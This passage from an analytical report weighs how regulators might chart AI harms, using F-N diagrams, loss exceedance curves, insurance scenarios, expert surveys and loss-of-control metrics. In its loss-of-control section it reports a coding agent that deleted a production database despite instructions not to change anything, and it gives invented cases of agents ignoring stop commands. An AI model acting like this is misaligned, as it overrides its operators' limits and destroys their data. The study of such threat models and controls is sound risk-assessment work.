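The team traced the failures to four patterns in how laws and reporting rules work, one of which is waiting for confirmed harm. SB 53 treats the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only once it has led to death, injury or property damage, which the developer may never see. By contrast, the World Health Organization's rules require countries to report every case of smallpox. An F-N diagram based on scenarios can include a risk before it causes harm, but one based on past deaths can't.

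Assessing every incident separately also hides harm that becomes serious only in total. The Grok images are the clearest example. A single image might score level 2 or 3, so a rule applied to one image at a time would never trigger a response, even after 3 million images.

Thresholds can also be impractical. The EU counts breaches of fundamental-rights duties as serious incidents, but a developer can't easily test for them using its own data. California's threshold is clear but so high that a data breach causing documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would not reach it. The EU's rules for finance use several lower thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses.

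The remaining pattern is applying rules for events to standing conditions. A chatbot with users worldwide will always have some harm spreading across borders, so that criterion is always met. If it triggers a response every time, people learn to ignore it. If the assessor disables it, nobody notices when the harm gets worse. Gomez and colleagues would rather watch for an unusual change in the rate, as banks do with fraud. An F-N diagram has the same limitation, because even a correct curve for the whole year wouldn't show that a standing condition had doubled since January.

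### Is the omission a fault?

Critics of a narrow focus on catastrophe argue that people tend to neglect what they don't measure. Gomez and colleagues write that the choice of thresholds determines which harms institutions attend to, and that casualties and property damage fit thresholds more easily than diffuse harms do. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, quotes Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, who warns against letting present harms become "part of the background noise". Mylius adds that privacy problems, misinformation and the erosion of rights look minor individually but are significant together.

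The history of F-N diagrams gives this argument some support, since the graphs in the summary of the 1975 reactor study left out the predicted cancers. Wei and Heim also observe that traditional safety science did not anticipate some of the harms AI can cause, including psychological manipulation and damage to mental health. F-N diagrams come from nuclear and chemical engineering, so they probably have the same gaps.

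Hoffmann makes a related criticism of policies based on a model's capability. Her review of incidents found that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with capability, and many incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems. A policy aimed only at the most capable models would not cover those systems. Her review is good evidence about common harms but weak evidence about catastrophes, because a few hundred incidents from news reports can't be expected to include an event that happens once in 1,000 years. Her wording, "to date", allows for this. Someone worried about engineered epidemics can accept her finding and still want separate rules for the most capable models.

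Defenders of the diagram can say that it shows how often an activity kills at least a given number of people at once, and that it misleads only if someone treats this as the whole of the risk. They can add that putting distress or lost privacy on the same axis would make the diagram less clear. The stress test gives this defence some support, because it showed that rules designed for events do not work for standing conditions. It may be better to measure those conditions separately than to force them into a diagram of events.

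Harms can also get attention without being on such a diagram. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok over the sexualised images, Britain's media regulator opened an investigation, and xAI restricted the feature. OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. It estimated that one update reduced poor responses in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%.

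These examples disprove the strongest version of the critics' argument, that harms left off the diagram go unmanaged, but they don't show that those harms are managed well. According to the OECD, the restrictions on Grok came only after widespread harm and public outcry. OpenAI chose its own measures and judged its own progress, and the clinicians who reviewed responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The critics would also need to show that drawing an F-N diagram takes attention away from other harms, and the sources on both sides leave that question open.

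By the defenders' standard, the diagram should include deaths caused by AI but need not include non-fatal harms such as deepfakes and emotional dependence. It fails that standard when nobody discovers that AI played a role. If attackers secretly used a chatbot to design a virus, for example, the resulting epidemic would be missing from the curve for AI. Suicides that a chatbot caused would also be missing if nobody could trace them to it. An analyst can reduce these errors with better evidence on causation, and can draw a wider uncertainty band to allow for the rest.

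Whether leaving out the other harms is a fault depends on what people use the diagram for. A health ministry planning for mass casualties doesn't need the diagram to show emotional dependence, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a chatbot needs to know about it. Suppose two chatbots have the same F-N curve, but one makes ten times as many users dependent on it. A rule based only on the curve would treat them the same. If the regulator added a separate limit on dependence, it could reject the worse one without changing the diagram. It would need regular figures on dependence to apply that limit, but Gomez and colleagues describe what companies have published so far as one-off snapshots.

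## Can the same curve be drawn for economic loss and other countable harms?

A regulator who wants to limit harms other than death can build the curve the same way for any harm that can be measured in units, as Rasmussen's team did for property damage.

Suppose, in another invented example, that criminals use AI to commit waves of fraud, which happen twice a year and cost $300 million each. An AI system that many banks rely on also has outages, which happen once every 20 years on average (a frequency of 0.05 a year) and cost $20 billion each.

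| Event | Frequency per year, f | Loss | F(loss) | f × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud wave | 2 | $0.3 billion | 2.05 | $0.6 billion |
| Outage | 0.05 | $20 billion | 0.05 | $1.0 billion |

Only an outage costs $1 billion or more, so F($1 billion) is 0.05 a year, or once every 20 years. The expected loss is again the area under the curve, 2.05 × $0.3 billion plus 0.05 × $19.7 billion, or $1.6 billion a year. About 95% of years have no outage, and losses in those years average $0.6 billion. Nobody dies in either kind of event, so an F-N diagram would show neither.

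Even when a harm has a unit, the analyst still has to define what counts as one event. If the analyst treats each fraud wave as 30,000 separate thefts of $10,000, F($300 million) drops from 2.05 to 0.05, although the victims lose the same amount.

### Floods and oil spills

Flood engineers draw frequency-damage (FD) curves for economic loss as well as F-N curves for deaths. The textbook chapter *Flood risk analysis* presents both for a Dutch area on the river Meuse with about 420,000 inhabitants. A flood there would cause €1.5 billion of damage on average, and the expected damage is €16.6 million a year, which implies a flood about once in 90 years. The larger floods could kill hundreds of people, and expected deaths are 0.3 a year.

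The same safety measure can affect the two curves differently. People can often predict high river water, so the analysts assume that 80% to 90% of residents leave in time. If deaths are proportional to the number who stay, the death toll without evacuation would be five to ten times as high. The damage would be about the same, because evacuation doesn't protect houses. A better warning system would therefore lower the F-N curve but hardly change the FD curve, while stronger dikes would lower both.

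*An overview of quantitative risk measures for loss of life* (Jonkman and colleagues, 2003) summarises about 25 other measures that engineers can use, covering both deaths and economic damage. In practice, most flood designs rely on expected annual damage, according to *“High probability/low damage” versus “low probability/high damage”* (Merz, 2009), and analysts often neglect effects on health. A diagram of monetary losses can therefore leave out harms too.

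The estimate of expected damage also depends on how many floods the analyst studies. Ward, de Moel and Aerts (2011) described the usual method, which is to estimate the damage from a few floods of different frequencies, join the points into a curve and measure the area under it. They noted that researchers knew little about how the choice of floods affects the result. For New York, Aerts (2013) used a full range of storm surges instead of a few standard ones and found a heavy tail of rare, extreme events, much of which a few standard floods might have missed.

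For oil spills, the horizontal axis can show tonnes spilled. DNV's *Ship Oil Spill Risk Models* (2011), prepared for Australia's maritime regulator, starts from worldwide accident records. Between 2000 and 2010, oil tankers spent 74,471 ship-years in service and had 39 collisions that spilled a known quantity of oil, or 0.00052 per tanker per year. At that rate, a fleet of 100 tankers would have one about every 19 years. DNV halved the spill rate for Australia, where all tankers have double hulls, and estimated how spill sizes vary for each type of accident. Multiplying the frequency of spills by the share of spills above each size gives the exceedance curve.

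Tonnes of oil spilled, like curies of radioactivity on Farmer's diagram, measure the size of a release, not the harm it causes. The same spill can do far more damage on a crowded coast than in the open ocean.

These curves mostly lack a criterion line. In *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria*, Baybutt (2012) explains that safety analysts usually convert damage to property and the environment into money, but reports knowing of no commonly used limits for either. Companies can manage without a line by comparing costs. In the invented example, a measure that halves the frequency of outages saves an expected $500 million a year, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that. But a bank with $10 billion can't survive losing $20 billion, however low the average loss is, which is one reason to look at the whole curve.

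### Insured losses

Insurers call the same graph a loss exceedance curve and use it to work out how much money they need to survive a bad year. The curve covers what the insurer would pay, which may be much less than the total loss.

If an insurer covers both events in the invented example but pays at most $500 million per event, its curve ends at $500 million. Its expected payments are $625 million a year, so victims bear the remaining $975 million of the expected annual loss. If the policy also excludes failures of critical infrastructure, the insurer may pay nothing for the outage. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), exclusions for war-like acts, nuclear harm and infrastructure failure, along with low limits per claim, leave the economy largely uninsured against catastrophes from advanced AI.

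Higher limits would help only up to a point. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers could cope with AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. It considers larger losses almost uninsurable by private markets. A government could mark this level on a loss exceedance curve to show where it might have to pay.

### Pricing AI disasters that have not happened

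Insurers can price car insurance from past claims, but there are no past claims for a new kind of AI disaster. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one group of people write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost. An agency would publish the estimates, commission another scenario and repeat the process. The underwriters would revise their estimates when real events happen.

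The model comes from a terrorism insurance programme in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks. In one, a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta spreads radioactive caesium over part of the city. The scenario specifies the explosive, the amount of caesium and the wind, and insurers estimate property damage, business interruption and workers' medical costs.

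This exercise mainly produces a loss, which gives a position on the horizontal axis but not a frequency. Carpenter and colleagues would ask for the probability as well. Their simplest model then adds up the losses over a period:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + ... + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t, and each Z is the cost of one disaster. A loss exceedance curve plots how often a disaster costs at least z. If disasters happen at an average rate of λ a year, that frequency is λ multiplied by the probability that a disaster costs at least z.

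The assumed distribution of costs strongly affects the right-hand end of the curve. Suppose a disaster happens once every ten years on average, with an average cost of $1 billion. Under an exponential distribution, which Carpenter and colleagues use as a simple illustration, a loss of at least $10 billion happens about once in 220,000 years. Under a power law with an exponent of 1.5 and the same average cost, it happens about once in 1,600 years. Carpenter and colleagues don't commit to either distribution, but they assume the average cost is finite. With the exponent of about 0.7 found for losses from nuclear incidents, the average would be infinite unless something limited the largest loss.

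Underwriters can price a detailed scenario more easily than a vague one, but each added detail makes the scenario less probable. If terrorists are equally likely to attack any of 50 cities, and attacks on each city have a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, attacks on all 50 together have a frequency of 1 in 2,000 a year. An analyst who plotted only attacks on one of these cities, such as Atlanta, would put the curve 50 times too low. Each scenario must therefore represent a whole category, like "pipe break" in Kaplan and Garrick's list. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details matter for estimating a category's cost and frequency.

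The proposal's main strength is that it makes people look for disasters outside the historical record. Carpenter and colleagues divide events into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has thought of, and each new scenario moves an event out of the last group. Keeping the writers separate from the underwriters should also help, since someone who has just invented a vivid disaster may overestimate its probability. But the method is supported by a mathematical model, not a trial with real underwriters. Using it could produce a much longer list of disasters with frequency estimates that are still badly wrong.

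In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) called on the US government to extend the exercise it already runs with insurers on terrorism losses to the most severe AI risks. This would be a cheap way to begin, because the exercise already exists. It should also cover losses above the policy limits, or the results will include only insured losses.

### What the cybercrime forecasts measure

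The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel has already made some forecasts in dollars. People reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The table shows the median expert's forecasts from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| AI progress until 2030 | Losses in 2026 | Losses in 2028 | Losses in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
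| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Losses in 2031 are 52% higher with rapid progress. The $24 billion difference is an estimate of what faster progress would add, not of all the cybercrime that AI causes, because criminals would use AI in both scenarios.

These are annual totals, so they don't show the size of individual crimes. Losses of $70 billion could come from seven million frauds of $10,000 each or from 70 thefts of $1 billion each. F($1 billion) would be zero in the first case and 70 a year in the second.

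An analyst can still draw a different curve, with the year's total loss on the horizontal axis and the probability of exceeding it on the vertical axis. For 2031, with rapid progress, the experts' forecasts give two points on this curve: about a 50% chance of losses above $70 billion, the median, and a 25% chance of losses of $93 billion or more. For a harm as common as fraud, the yearly total may be more useful than the size of each crime. It is much less useful for a rare outage, and two points near the middle of the range are little help in estimating the chance of an extremely bad year.

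### Separate curves or a common unit?

A regulator concerned with deaths, money and injuries can publish a curve for each or convert everything to one unit. With separate curves, nobody has to decide how much money or how many injuries equal one death, and analysts can check each curve against records of that harm. But the curves can conflict, as those for cancers and contaminated land did in the 1975 reactor study.

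Separate curves also don't show which harms happen together. Suppose one technology has a single possible disaster, with a frequency of 0.01 a year, that kills 100 people and costs $10 billion. A second technology has two possible disasters, each with that same frequency. One kills 100 people and costs nothing, and the other costs $10 billion and kills nobody. Both technologies have the same F-N curve and the same loss curve, but the first has a disaster about every 100 years and the second about every 50. A single curve in a common unit would show the difference because the analyst would add up the harms within each event before drawing it.

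Economists compare deaths with money by using the value of preventing a death, such as the £1.65 million in HSE's guidance. They can estimate this value from what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. The figure is not the price of a particular person's life, and few people would accept $5 million in exchange for certain death.

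Injuries can count as fractions of a death. If a serious injury has a weight of 0.1, an accident with three deaths and 40 serious injuries counts as seven deaths. With a weight of 0.01, it counts as 3.4. California's SB 53 effectively uses a weight of 1 for serious injuries, so the same accident counts as 43 casualties, just below the law's threshold.

A chart in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* has both deaths and dollars along its horizontal axis. This is convenient for showing several engineering projects at once, but it puts each number of deaths beside a sum of money, and readers could take the two as equivalent.

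### How the value of a death moves the curve

The toxic release from the first invented example can be added to the fraud and the outage. It kills 2,000 people and has a frequency of 0.001 a year. For simplicity, it is assumed to do no financial damage.

| Value per death | Size of the release | F($1 billion) | F($30 billion) | Total expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $200 million | 0.050 | 0 | $1.6 billion |
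| $20 million | $40 billion | 0.051 | 0.001 | $1.64 billion |
| $2 billion | $4 trillion | 0.051 | 0.001 | $5.6 billion |

At the lowest value for a death, the release counts as a smaller event than a fraud wave, while at the highest it is 200 times as large as the outage. The sizes of the fraud and the outage don't change, so changing the value of a death changes the shape of the curve as well as its position.

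The value placed on a death also affects which danger a regulator deals with first. Preventing the outages saves an expected $1 billion a year, and preventing the release saves two expected deaths a year. The release takes priority only if each death is valued at more than $500 million, far above HSE's figure or Høj's 7 million Swiss francs. But on an F-N diagram, the release is 200 times more frequent than the British line for an industrial site allows. That line was not drawn for AI, but converting deaths and economic losses to a common unit can still hide a danger that would be visible on a separate curve for deaths.

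In the Dutch flood example, the conversion would change very little. At €5 million per death, the expected 0.3 deaths a year add €1.5 million to the €16.6 million of damage. Deaths would make up half the total only at about €55 million each.

A value per death based on small risks is also hard to defend for enormous disasters. At $10 million per death, killing everyone would count as a loss of $82,000 trillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. Values based on what people will pay for safety give less weight to deaths in poor countries, because people with less money can pay less. A regulator could use one value worldwide, but that would be an ethical decision rather than a measurement of what people will pay.

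For these reasons, separate curves are the better default for AI. A common unit is still useful for comparing the costs and benefits of a safety measure, as long as the analyst shows how the results change with the value assigned to a death.

### Exchange rates that nobody intended

Many AI policies and surveys use thresholds that combine deaths and money. Dividing a threshold's amount of money by its number of deaths gives an implied exchange rate. The last column of the table applies each rate to an event that kills 1,000 people and does $5 billion of damage.

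| Threshold | Deaths or casualties | Money | Implied rate | Size of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT expert survey, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 per death | $5.1 billion |
| xAI, 2025 policy | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million per death | $15 billion |
| California, SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million per casualty | $25 billion |
| Forecasting panel | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion per death | $2,005 billion |

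The highest rate is 20,000 times the lowest. The 1,000 deaths make up 2% of the event's size at the lowest rate and nearly all of it at the highest.

None of these thresholds was meant as an exchange rate. SB 53, for example, treats either amount of harm as serious enough, but lawmakers didn't have to decide that the two are equally bad. The implied rates become a problem when an analyst uses the thresholds to place events on one axis or compares forecasts that use different thresholds.

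### The MIT survey's ten kinds of harm

The lowest rate comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts on 24 areas of AI risk. The survey, led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, was run in late 2025 as a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was within five years.

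The levels cover ten kinds of harm. They come from a CSET classification, to which MIT added measurable criteria. The table summarises the top two levels, as MIT FutureTech presents them.

| Kind of harm | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Up to 1 million deaths | Over 1 million deaths |
| Infrastructure | Regional or national collapse | Continental or global collapse |
| Property damage | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion or more |
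| Financial loss | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion or more |
| Environment | Widespread ecosystem collapse | Continental or global devastation |
| Toxic or malicious content | Coordinated attacks or mass radicalisation | Breakdown of society or of trust worldwide |
| Unequal treatment | Systemic oppression | Systemic oppression worldwide |
| Human and civil rights | Violations affecting up to millions of people | Complete loss of rights |
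| Democracy | Authoritarian takeover | Global collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |
| Privacy | Breach affecting over 1 million people | Total surveillance or global loss of privacy |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if current practices continue. The highest average estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. If governments and companies take cost-effective precautions, the estimates stay above 10% for five risks and are at least 5% for all 24.

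Saeri and colleagues argue that many systems of risk regulation would call a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years intolerable. At a steady rate, that chance is equivalent to about one catastrophe every 47 years. They also warn that the percentages summarise beliefs, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%.

The MIT survey's percentages can't go on an F-N diagram as the frequency of events with a million deaths. The forecasting panel's median forecasts imply about a 16% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The survey's figure for dangerous capabilities alone is higher, even though its threshold is a million deaths rather than 50 and its period is slightly shorter. Part of the difference may come from the survey's use of averages, which a few very high answers can raise, and part from its inclusion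 of harms such as the collapse of democracy.

The experts' estimates can't go on a loss curve either, because nobody knows which of the ten harms each expert had in mind. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. They also acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equally bad, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

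The implied dollar value of a death even changes within the scale. Severe harm begins at 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death. It ends at 1 million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. The financial levels also have a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, so the invented outage, at $20 billion, counts as neither severe nor catastrophic.

Average scores on such a scale hide the size of the worst outcomes. The survey numbers the levels from 1 to 5, so a risk that is certain to cause level 3 harm has the same average score as a risk with a 50% chance of level 1 and a 50% chance of level 5. But level 3 means a loss of $1 million to $100 million, while a 50% chance of a level 5 loss of $100 billion is an expected loss of $50 billion.

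### Counting a loss twice

Converting everything to money makes it easy to count the same loss more than once. If an outage costs a hospital $10 million and its insurer pays the bill, the loss is $10 million, not $20 million. If a stolen design costs a company $1 billion in future profits, its market value may also fall by $1 billion, but that drop reflects the same lost profits. An analyst can avoid these mistakes by tracing each loss from one party to the next and counting it only for the party that finally bears it.

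Overlapping categories are harder to separate. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The probabilities for the five risks with the highest average severity add up to 90%. If the five were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%, and if they overlapped completely, it could be as low as 21.5%. The survey didn't ask for the combined probability, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring from the separate figures that a catastrophe is likely.

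Experts in the survey must score each risk at the highest level that any kind of harm reaches, which avoids double counting within that risk. But a disaster that is severe in one kind of harm then gets the same score as one that is equally severe in all ten. Listing each scenario once, with a separate estimate for each kind of harm, would avoid both problems.

### Losses that are gains to others

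When an outage stops production, the output is lost to everyone, but when AI replaces workers, part of what they lose may go to someone else. Suppose 400,000 people each lose $50,000 a year in wages, for a total of $20 billion. Their employers save that $20 billion, pay $5 billion of it to AI companies, and keep the other $15 billion.

If the analyst counts only the workers' losses, this change is as large as the invented outage. If the analyst subtracts the gains, the net loss is zero and the change disappears from the curve. Neither result describes the change well, because the first equates it with a disaster that benefits nobody and the second leaves out the 400,000 people who lost their income. One expert in the MIT survey described the same conflict, in which automation takes jobs in some sectors while creating wealth for those who own and control the AI systems.

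The fact that the winners from automation could compensate the losers doesn't help workers who never receive the money. Economists could use that fact to argue for the net figure, but it is a reason to tax the winners. Analysts also don't subtract gains consistently. Fraud moves money from one person to another too, yet nobody would subtract the criminals' gain from the cost of a $300 million fraud. Excluding that gain is a judgement about whose interests count, and choosing between gross and net losses from automation requires a similar judgement.

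Reporting each group's losses separately, with the gains next to them, would be clearer. For a sudden wave of redundancies, an analyst could also put the number of people who lose their jobs on the horizontal axis, which avoids choosing a price for a lost job. That works for 400,000 redundancies in one month, but not for the same number spread over ten years with no identifiable event.

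## How can loss of control and slow, widespread harm be represented?

Some harms can't be plotted on a curve of deaths or dollars, because losing control of an AI system has no natural unit and emotional dependence on chatbots doesn't happen as separate events that can be counted. For loss of control, a regulator could limit how often it happens, grade how severe each case is, or track an indicator of who is really making decisions. For slow, widespread harm, the share of people affected is a more useful measure than frequency.

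### Limiting the event itself

Suppose people lose control of AI system A 0.01 times a year on average, and 1% of these events kill a million people while the rest kill nobody. The system's F-N curve is flat at 0.0001 a year from one death to a million, and the events that kill nobody don't appear on it. Another system, B, could have the same curve even if people lost control of it far less often.

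| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control | Once in 100 years | Once in 10,000 years |
| Share of these events that kill a million people | 1% | 100% |
| Height of the F-N curve | 0.0001 a year | 0.0001 a year |
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of losing control within 50 years | 39% | 0.5% |

Anyone who thinks losing control is bad in itself would prefer B. Even someone who cares only about deaths has a reason to prefer it, because the 1% is probably a guess. If the true share is 10%, A's curve is ten times too low, whereas B's share can't go any higher.

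Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem with core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and starts to fail. Most such accidents would kill hardly anyone, as at Three Mile Island, but any of them could become much worse. In 1990, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, whether or not any radioactivity escapes (Callan, 1997, *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective*). *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists similar targets from other countries, along with targets for large releases of radioactivity.

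| Country or body | Core damage, per reactor per year | Large release, per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Japan | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Canada, international advisory group INSAG | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Finland | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| France, Russia | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The release targets are 10 to 100 times stricter than the core-damage targets, so a reactor that only just meets both must contain its radioactivity in at least nine out of ten core-damage accidents. An AI regulator could set a similar pair of limits, one for losing control at all and one for failing to regain it quickly. With the American figures, system A would exceed the first limit by a factor of 100. System B would meet the first limit exactly but, if nobody could regain control of it, would exceed the second by a factor of ten.

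### What the nuclear regulators decided

Callan's paper discussed whether to make the core-damage benchmark a fundamental safety goal, with the same status as the goals for public health. The staff thought the public might understand such a goal more easily. It would also be less uncertain, because analysts wouldn't have to predict what happens after the core melts. This advantage would probably be greater for AI, since it is very hard to predict what a system would do once nobody could stop it.

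However, the benchmark was stricter than the health goals, so some plants that met those goals would have failed it. A core-damage goal without a matching goal for containment could also have led companies to neglect containment. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, reports that the commission rejected the change in June 2000. It kept a statement that it aims to prevent severe core damage, partly because such accidents can erode public confidence in nuclear power.

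The benchmark stayed in use, but mainly as a way to prevent deaths. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, describes it as a surrogate for later deaths from cancer. The nuclear example therefore supports limiting loss of control before anyone dies, but gives less support to treating human control as a goal in itself, which would need a separate argument.

Callan also pointed out that yearly averages can hide short periods of much higher risk, such as certain operations while a reactor is shut down. An AI company could switch off some safeguards for a one-week test and still meet a yearly limit. A separate limit for such periods would prevent this.

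### What counts as losing control?

A frequency limit works only if people agree on what to count. The commission's staff spent years trying to define a "large release" that should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. They gave up in 1993 because they couldn't find a definition that wasn't much stricter than the health goals.

Definitions of loss of control differ even more. The EU's code of practice refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Gruetzemacher, in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), uses the narrower definition from the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. In 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to change anything. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues note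 in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) that this incident would count under a literal reading of the EU's definition but not under the narrower one. The choice of definition could therefore change the yearly frequency from large to zero.

The limit also needs a unit, for the same reason a criterion line does. If the American core-damage limit applied to each of a million AI agents, people could lose control of 100 of them every year without exceeding it.

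Better records would make loss of control easier to represent. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, reviewed 22 incidents and 102 safety evaluations, and found that none of the evaluations reported everything needed to estimate a full set of rates. Bouke separates how often an agent tries to exceed its limits from how often the barriers around it fail. If agents make 1,000 attempts a year and the barriers fail 1% of the time, ten attempts succeed. Better barriers could cut that to five without making the agents less likely to try. A company that recorded only successful attempts couldn't tell whether the drop came from changes in its agents or its barriers.

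### Grading how bad the loss is

A frequency limit counts a ten-minute loss of control the same as a permanent one, so a regulator also needs a way to grade severity. Gruetzemacher first separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible, then divides the costly cases into three classes by the response they need. Class 0 needs measures such as automatic kill switches, Class 1 may need national networks to be shut down, and Class 2 may need power supplies to be shut down.

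These classes are practical for emergency planners, but they depend on a country's preparedness as well as the danger. The same AI system might need a Class 2 response in one country and a Class 1 response in another that had made its networks easier to isolate. The response can also do great harm, for example if people die because the authorities cut the power.

Stix and colleagues, at the safety organisation Apollo Research, grade the outcome instead. They reviewed 130 publications and found 40 scenarios involving loss of control, of which 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They rated each of the 12 on severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and on persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. This led them to three degrees:

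- Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain. It stays below about $1.4 billion in losses, a threshold adapted from an American assessment of national risks.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, but people can eventually contain it. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The other four scenarios belong here.

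The two ratings are useful in principle, but Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal of their chart, so the chart can't show a harm that is severe but brief, or mild but permanent. They acknowledge that severity and persistence can differ and that the boundaries between the degrees are inexact.

Money is a poor measure for some of the most important cases. If officials can't correct the AI systems running a country's public services, but the services keep running well, the economic damage might be zero, and a permanent loss of control would fall in the mildest category. Separate ratings for extent, duration and reversibility would represent that loss better, as these invented cases show.

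| Invented event | Extent | Duration | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent deletes a database | One company | Ten minutes | Yes, from a backup |
| Trading agents ignore commands to stop | Banks in 30 countries | Three days | Yes, within a month |
| Officials can't correct or replace the AI that runs public services | One country | Indefinite | No known way |

The first event is the mildest on every measure. The other two are harder to rank because one affects more countries and the other may never end. A regulator could leave them unranked or decide openly that permanence matters more.

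Gomez and colleagues assess reversibility by whether people can contain the system, restore control over it, repair the technical damage and repair the damage to society. An incident may be reversible in only some of these ways. For example, engineers might regain control of an agent and rebuild everything it deleted, but they couldn't make private medical records secret again after the agent had published them.

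### A frequency limit for each grade

Aviation already combines severity grades with frequencies. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* summarises American guidance on aircraft failures, which covers effects well short of a crash.

| Grade | Effect on the aircraft | Frequency per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margins | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margins | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million |
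| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margins | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 billion |
| Catastrophic | Normally loss of the aircraft | Less than 1 in 1 billion |

The guidance also grades how a failure affects the crew, from slightly increasing their workload to leaving them unable to do their jobs reliably. A failure that makes it harder for the pilots to fly safely can therefore count as major even if nobody is hurt. A regulator would want something similar for AI.

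Applied to AI, this approach would give an exceedance curve with named grades along the bottom instead of numbers. Each grade could still have a limit, but the distances between grades would be arbitrary, so the slope of the curve and the area under it would be meaningless.

### Tracking an indicator

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Frequencies and grades suit sudden loss of control. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can also be "creeping", so nobody can say when it happened. Gruetzemacher's examples include people depending on AI for so long that they lose essential skills or can't agree to switch it off. The recorded frequency of such losses might stay at zero until it was too late to act.

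An indicator can show gradual change without a starting date. For example, the expert panel in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. Two are now, China and Russia, according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. The median expert expected little change overall. Assuming rapid AI progress, however, the median expert gave about a 25% chance of four or more authoritarian economies and a 5% chance of five or more.

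These two probabilities could go on an exceedance curve with the number of countries on the horizontal axis instead of deaths. The curve would describe the state of the world in 2040 rather than the number of events per year. It would also count every country equally, so an authoritarian turn in India would have the same weight as one in Canada, which has far fewer people.

The forecast is relevant because some experts expected rapid AI progress to strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. But the number of authoritarian economies is a weak indicator of lost control, because it mainly indicates whether a few people hold most of the power. An authoritarian government might have firm control of its AI systems, while a democracy might hold free elections but leave most decisions to systems that nobody understands.

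A more direct indicator might be whether essential services can still work without AI. Suppose 95 out of 100 hospitals pass a one-day test with their AI systems switched off, and five years later only 60 do. No single day in those five years would count as a loss of control, but the decline would be obvious. Hospitals might learn to pass the test without becoming less dependent on AI, so inspectors would need to vary it and give little warning.

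### Prevalence instead of frequency

Some governments already assess long-term pressures separately from sudden emergencies. Britain, for example, published an analysis of chronic risks in 2025 alongside its register of acute ones. The distinction matters for AI because a frequency measures how often something happens, which does not suit a condition that is always present.

Health researchers describe such conditions by their prevalence, which is the share of people who have the condition at a given time, and by the rate of new cases. Suppose 1,000 people a week become dependent on a chatbot, and the dependence lasts ten weeks on average. About 10,000 people are dependent at any time. If a change to the chatbot halves the duration, that number falls to about 5,000 while the rate of new cases stays the same, so reporting only one of the two measures would be incomplete.

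The number of people matters as well as the percentage. If the number of people using a chatbot doubles and 0.07% of them still show signs of a mental health emergency, twice as many people may need help. Separate figures for children and other vulnerable groups would also be useful, since Gomez and colleagues think the same chatbot response can do much more harm to someone who already has psychosis.

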